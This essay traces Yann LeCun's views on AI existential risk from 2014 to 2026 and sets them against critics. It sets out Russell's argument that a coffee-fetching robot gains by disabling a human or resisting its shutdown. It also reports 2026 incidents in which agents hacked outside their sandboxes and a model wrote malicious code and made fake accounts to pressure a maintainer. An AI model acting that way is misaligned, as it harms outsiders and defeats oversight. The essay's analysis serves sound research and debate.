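Some of the people who expect very fast progress have tried to estimate its ceiling. The research group Forethought, in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), agreed with LeCun that infinite progress is implausible. It estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ calculations and assumed that training a future model, GPT-6, would take 10²⁹, so better software could make training 100,000 times more efficient before it matched a person. Forethought added another four to ten factors of ten because the brain is not the best possible learner. The middle of the resulting range is about a trillionfold improvement. Each step is a guess, and Forethought calls the work a rough research note. Forethought also says that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress much earlier, so LeCun's charge that futurists ignore friction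 does not apply to it.

Danger doesn't require a singularity in the strict sense. Chalmers thought that human thinking was unlikely to be near the physical limits, so machines might go far beyond it in a fairly short time and then stop improving. Adding the sigmoid's friction term to the third curve in the table keeps the curve finite, but it still rises suddenly. Its rate of change becomes x²(1 − x/1000), and it never exceeds 1,000, but it passes 500 just after time 1, whereas the ordinary sigmoid takes until about time 6.9. In a 2025 model of AI that improves its own software, Davidson and Houlden assumed that the process would eventually fizzle out, but still thought it about 60% likely to compress more than three years of progress into a shorter period.

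The word "singularity" has also become looser since 2014. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, from July 2026: "We are, like, in the singularity now." Altman was clearly not talking about an infinite quantity, so LeCun's mathematical objection does not apply to his usage.

### The two answers on risk

In the AMA, a user asked LeCun for his biggest hopes and fears about AI. In the answer preserved in the LessWrong comment, he began with misuse, saying that societies would have to work out guidelines and safety measures, as they had for nuclear technology and biotechnology. He hoped that AI would help people find information and protect their privacy, reduce traffic accidents by driving their cars, and help doctors make decisions. He said it would have "a profound impact on society", and that people had to prepare by establishing rules, for example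 on privacy. He expected AI to come progressively rather than "one day out of the blue", which would give people time to think about how to deal with it.

The other question was about Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the project of building highly capable AI whose goals are safe for people. Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, feared that a machine with the wrong goals could improve itself until nobody could stop it, and wanted researchers to solve this problem before anyone built one. The questioner asked whether the effort was premature or fully worth the time. Without judging Yudkowsky's project, LeCun replied that researchers were still "very, very far" from machines intelligent enough to present an existential risk, so there was time to think. But he added that "it's a problem we have to take very seriously", as people had done with biotechnology and nuclear technology.

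LeCun never set out the whole argument in one place, but the two answers together contain these premises:

1. Machines that could threaten humanity's existence are very far off.
2. AI will arrive gradually.
3. Gradual arrival leaves time to decide how to deal with it.
4. The problem still deserves to be taken very seriously.

The first premise fits badly with LeCun's fog comparison. He was right that AI researchers had often underestimated how hard their problems were, which is a reason to expect delay. But drivers who cannot see a wall ahead also cannot see how near their destination is. LeCun gave no date and named no sign that would show the goal was getting closer.

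The second premise is plausible, and LeCun's doubts about the singularity support it. But progress can be gradual without being slow, as the curve with friction shows. People also need to recognize the dangerous stage when they reach it, which is harder if each new system is only a little better than the last.

At the end of his answer about hopes and fears, LeCun said that the arrival of AI would be neither more nor less disruptive than that of indoor plumbing, vaccines, the car, television or the internet. This is difficult to reconcile with the fourth premise. These inventions changed daily life enormously, so he was not calling AI trivial, but none of them threatened to end the human species. He left out nuclear technology, although he had used it as a comparison earlier in the same answer. The most charitable reading is that he expected ordinary disruption in the coming decades and existential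 risk only much later, but he did not say so, and he gave no argument for the comparison.

It is also unclear what LeCun thought the existential risk was. A commenter in the LessWrong thread complained that people who talk about "AI risks" often mean completely different things. One person may be thinking of lost jobs or privacy, and another of five people in a basement who launch a self-improving program that converts the world into computing hardware. The commenter wanted LeCun, Yudkowsky, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, to discuss what they meant and where they disagreed. The commenter argued that a yes or no on whether AI could be a risk reveals very little. LeCun's "very seriously" has the same problem. He may have accepted Yudkowsky's fear of a machine with the wrong goals, or he may have meant the kind of care that people owe to any powerful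 technology.

The third premise has a practical gap, because people may have time and not use it. Yudkowsky's supporters could have agreed that there was time and replied that they were using it. LeCun did not say who should do the thinking or when they should start, and his two comparisons suggest different answers about timing. Biologists suspended some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety guidelines a year later, while the technique was still new. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan less than seven years later. Governments did not open the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons for signature until 1968.

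## From "very seriously" to "zero concerns": LeCun on existential risk, 2015 to 2026

### An open letter and an interview, 2015

LeCun signed an open letter on AI safety that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, released on 11 January 2015, eight months after the AMA. Galef (2015) wrote in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* that, according to the letter, AI was now progressing so rapidly that researchers should work on making it "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists LeCun among the prominent signatories, along with Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yudkowsky. George and Phoenix of Vicarious, the company LeCun had called "mostly hype", also signed.

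Such a mixed group could agree on the letter because its recommendations were so modest. It mentions "potential pitfalls" and recommends research to ensure that AI systems do what people want, but does not mention extinction. LeCun's signature is consistent with his 2014 answer but adds nothing to it.

The same year he gave a long interview to Lee Gomes of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, and the blog post *Brains, real and metaphorical* reprinted some highlights. LeCun repeated that progress that looks exponential would probably level off. He would not rule out people downloading their minds into computers, because technology was advancing so quickly. But he thought some possibilities were so remote that they were science fiction, and that there was "no reason to worry about it just now". He treated remoteness here as a reason not to worry yet, whereas in the AMA he had treated it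 as giving people time to think. However, the interview remark was about downloaded minds and not directly about extinction.

According to one listener's summary of a recorded discussion from around that time, LeCun said that important issues would arise once human-level AI was near, and that until then people should discuss them but not act. Waiting works only if people still have enough time to prepare at that point.

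### Brakes, malice and side effects, 2016 and 2017

LeCun's tone changed in a February 2016 Facebook post, which *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprinted. LeCun called an "AI Apocalypse" "extremely unlikely" and said any risk of one was at least a few decades away. He wrote that robots could take over the world only after a long series of stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine and no brakes.

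He also said that if somebody built a general AI that was "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable", other people could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. With equal computing power, he argued, the narrow AI would win because the general one would have to use some of its resources to conquer the world.

LeCun put all this between mock tags that marked it as not really serious. Muehlhauser assumed that the joke covered only the duel between the machines, and answered the rest. He is a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. He agreed that the danger was probably decades away and pointed out that people who worried about it had said so all along. But he said their worry was that a system pursuing an ordinary goal would do harm as a side effect, and that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolent AI.

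Muehlhauser quoted Russell's version of the problem, in which a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a program divides 100 units of river water between a factory and a town downstream. If the objective counts only the factory's output, and output rises with the water it receives, the best solution gives the factory all 100 units and the town none, although nobody programmed any malice.

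LeCun could say that leaving out the town is the kind of stupid mistake he meant, but the car comparison makes such mistakes look easier to avoid than they are. Car designers all know that a car has to stop, whereas Russell was concerned about variables nobody had thought to include.

Around mid-2016, LeCun answered questions on Quora. City A.M.'s *Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity* quotes him as saying that an existential threat was not impossible, "but we would have to be very stupid to let that happen". He again proposed the second AI, this time with no sign of joking, and said it would win just as a virus can kill a more intelligent human. The example supports his point about specialization, but it also helps his critics, because a virus can kill people without any wish to dominate them.

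About a year later, he directly addressed the problem of side effects in an Axios interview, *Facebook's Yann LeCun*. The interviewer imagined an investment program that maximizes its returns by buying a large amount of food and destroying the rest of the world's supply. LeCun replied that society already has checks and balances. Most companies simply maximize profits, he said, and laws keep them from wrecking the economy. He said the same would be true of AI, though learning to build reliable systems would take time, as it had with aeroplanes.

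This is a better answer than the one about malevolence, because it accepts that a badly chosen goal can do harm. But laws restrain companies because governments can detect and punish offences, which might not be possible with a system much more capable than its regulators. Engineers could also learn from early air crashes because each one killed a limited number of people. LeCun may have felt no urgency about such cases because he still thought human-level machines were decades away, as he told Castellanos (2017) in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*.

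### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate? The dispute of 2019

On 26 September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out a fuller argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, and argued that intelligence does not supply the goal. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, and among our primate ancestors intelligence also helped individuals to dominate others. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so people can give them goals without either drive. As evidence that intelligence does not require a drive to dominate, they pointed to female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies.

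They did expect people to use AI as a weapon, and in their worst case armies of superintelligent robots would fight a third world war under human command. Such a war could threaten humanity's existence, so the article disputes the risk of an accidental takeover by machines, not existential risk in general.

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where Russell and Bengio joined the discussion. Russell argued that a machine needs no drive to dominate, because self-preservation is useful for almost any goal. Researchers call such an intermediate aim an instrumental goal. Russell's example was a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, and the robot can press a button that disables the human.

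Let the coffee be worth 1 and let p be the probability that the human switches the robot off before it delivers. The expected rewards are:

- leave the human alone: 1 − p
- disable the human first: 1

The second plan is better whenever p is above zero. If p is 0.01, the robot gains only a hundredth of a cup of coffee, but nothing in its objective counts against harming the human.

LeCun replied that nobody would build such a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. He is clearly right about the example, because a penalty M for disabling the human reduces the second reward to 1 − M, so any M larger than p removes the incentive. Zador added that attacking people would be risky for the robot because they might retaliate.

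But a penalty covers only what its designers listed. If the robot can lock the door to the room that contains the off switch, its expected reward is again 1 and it incurs no penalty. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many such exceptions to write each one into an objective. Russell proposed that people stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine uncertain about what people wanted would avoid disturbing things whose value was unclear to it.

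LeCun also said that the robot's reason to protect itself would end when it delivered the coffee, that people could physically attack it, and that a specialized machine could defeat it. He argued that instrumental goals are weaker than built-in ones, since otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. In his own article, he acknowledges that male orangutans sometimes fight over females, which weakens this example.

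LeCun then mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that Facebook's designers had given the wrong objective to a system that connected with billions of people every day. LeCun found this unremarkable because people had noticed the bad effects and corrected them, as manufacturers had with early jetliners that lost their wings and early cars that had no seat belts. These examples fit badly with his remark about brakes, because in both cases competent engineers did leave out a safeguard and learned from the accidents.

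By the end, the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. LeCun accepted that nobody can foresee every effect of an objective, so people must be able to change it when something goes wrong. He doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Russell's robot example applies to such corrections too, because the robot has the same reason to resist a new objective as to resist the off switch. Either could stop it from fetching the coffee.

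Bengio tried to mediate. He thought LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining risk. But he also worried that as systems grew more powerful, each mistake would do more damage and leave less time to react. LeCun suggested that equally powerful AI could set the objectives if people no longer could. Bengio answered from experience that networks trained to judge other networks tend to be biased, and that training a system against a fixed judge doesn't work.

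LeCun also said that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous. Developers trained each one in advance, and it could not depart from what it had learned when carrying out its task. Until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he thought, people were "arguing about the sex of angels".

### A nearer danger and a firmer no, 2023 and 2024

LeCun's language became much harsher in 2023. In June, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quoted him calling an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". In TIME's profile and interview, *Yann LeCun*, he likened such fears to those of an "apocalyptic cult".

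That year's Munk Debate, held in Toronto, was on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argued for the motion, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The essay *Munk AI debate*, by a supporter of the motion, reports that LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years. He said it might come from research such as his own, but would not come from LLMs.

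This was a large change from the "very, very far" of 2014. The lower end of his range was now close, and he was working on the technology himself. Arguing against the motion, he said that people would solve the safety problem, and that good people with powerful AI would stop bad people with powerful AI.

The essay compares this to the risk of fire in a city. A resident may reasonably say that fires seldom spread, but they seldom spread because the fire chief takes the possibility extremely seriously. On this view, LeCun's optimism gives no reason to reject the motion. Saying that LLMs are not the route to human-level AI doesn't help much either. The essay argues that nobody would object to calling a giant meteor an existential threat just because it wasn't due to hit the Earth until 2123.

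LeCun and the essay's author also disagree about engineering. LeCun believed he knew roughly how to build a human-level AI that would remain subservient. The author expected that design to produce machines that pursued their own interests with no regard for people. If so, there might be no good AI to stop the bad one, and LeCun's other defences would fail too. No one can test either prediction directly, because nobody has built LeCun's design at close to human level.

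In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal asked LeCun whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, and he answered "that's complete B.S.," according to TechSpot. He said LLMs lacked persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world, and were not as smart as a house cat. He did not rule out achieving artificial general intelligence in another way. If he was right about these defects, they are a reason to think LLMs are harmless, but not a reason to think the same of the systems he hoped would replace them.

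### Rogue agents and leaky sandboxes, 2026

LeCun kept criticizing LLMs in 2026. "AI sucks," he told a full hall in April, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). But by then companies were using LLMs as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some agents had attacked computers outside their tests. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

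Forlini (2026) asked him about this for Fortune in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In the article, "zero concerns" describes his view of the rogue-agent incidents, though the headline of 1 October applies it to extinction. He said he was not worried "at all" about extinction. He blamed the incidents on poor human oversight and badly built sandboxes, the closed-off environments meant to keep a program away from other computers. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do."

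This is an odd defence of AI. In the passage Muehlhauser had quoted ten years earlier, Russell warned that with such systems "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

The UK government's AI Security Institute investigated another incident from July, which happened during its own cybersecurity tests. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes the first report, which counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. The institute had switched off the models' safety filters. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

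The AI Security Institute's findings support half of LeCun's explanation. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published three weeks after his interview, the institute describes work to improve its sandboxes and monitoring, and says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. But it also found that alignment failures contributed to the incident, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended or respect its limits.

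Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. A better sandbox would have contained the attack but not changed this behaviour, which matters more as people use agents outside sandboxes.

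The incident is also a modest point in Russell's favour. Nobody asked for the fake accounts, which were an intermediate step towards the model's goal. LeCun's 2019 claim that AI systems had no way to depart from their original behaviour no longer holds. The failed attack was still very far from threatening humanity's existence, and people were able to stop the tests and repair the sandbox, as LeCun would expect.

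In the Fortune interview LeCun also criticized the people who warn about AI. He called effective altruism, a philanthropic and philosophical movement with many members who work on AI risk, "super toxic" and a "complete disaster". He said that its followers in AI laboratories suffered from paranoia, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was "completely deluded". Amodei denies being an effective altruist. LeCun may be right that the warnings frighten the public and damage the industry, but that has no bearing on whether they are true, and the coffee example doesn't depend on who presents it.

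On 12 October, in Seoul, he returned to his older arguments. iNews24's Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026) quotes him as calling an AI takeover science fiction. He said that AI develops gradually in many fields, so no machine with superhuman powers could suddenly appear and rule humanity. He also said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft, and that developers can fine-tune LLMs to avoid dangerous answers. The claim about fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with his own criticism that such training can never cover all the questions people ask.

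The two scientists who shared the Turing Award with LeCun now hold the opposite view. Hinton left Google in 2023 and warned that AI was becoming more dangerous as companies exploited more powerful systems. Bengio's view has changed more than LeCun's since 2019. While mediating a debate on Facebook that year, he thought that dangerous superhuman machines were not imminent. By November 2026 he was warning that they were, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. The three men's disagreement shows that expertise in neural networks does not settle the question, and LeCun's suspicion of effective altruists is not a rebuttal to the arguments Bengio was already making in 2019.

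### What LeCun kept, added and dropped

LeCun still says, as he did in the AMA, that AI will arrive gradually and that existing systems are nowhere near dangerous enough to threaten humanity. He also still compares AI with earlier technologies. In 2014 he mentioned nuclear technology and biotechnology as well as cars and plumbing, but since 2016 he has mostly used cars and aircraft, whose makers could learn from accidents.

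LeCun now thinks human-level AI is closer than he did in the AMA, yet he has become more dismissive of existential risk. Distance by itself can't explain his confidence in 2023, so his case now rests mostly on arguments he added from 2016 onwards: that only very stupid engineers would omit the safeguards, that machines will have no drive to dominate, and that specialized or well-designed AI can defeat a dangerous one. None of these strictly contradicts the AMA, since a person can take brakes very seriously and still be sure that no carmaker will forget them. But LeCun no longer says that people have to take existential risk very seriously, and he now treats those who do as part of the problem.

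| Year | Distance | Gradual arrival | Source of danger | Remedy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | "Very, very far" | Yes, which leaves time to think | Misuse; existential danger left undefined | Rules, guidelines and thought in advance | Take it "very seriously" |
| 2016 | At least a few decades | Not raised in the Facebook post | Malevolent design or gross engineering mistakes | Sensible engineering; a narrow AI to destroy a bad one | "Extremely unlikely" |
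| 2019 | No design yet for an autonomous machine | Implied: people correct faults as they appear | Weapons, economic disruption and bad objectives | Safeguards in the objective; defensive AI | No high risk of an accidental existential threat |
| 2023 | Perhaps 5 to 20 years, but not through LLMs | Not part of his reported case | Bad people with powerful AI | Solve the safety problem; good AI against bad | "Preposterously ridiculous" |
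| 2026 | Current AI not smart enough; LLMs not the route | Yes, so no sudden takeover | Leaky sandboxes and poor oversight | Better system design, fine-tuning and safety standards | Not worried "at all" |
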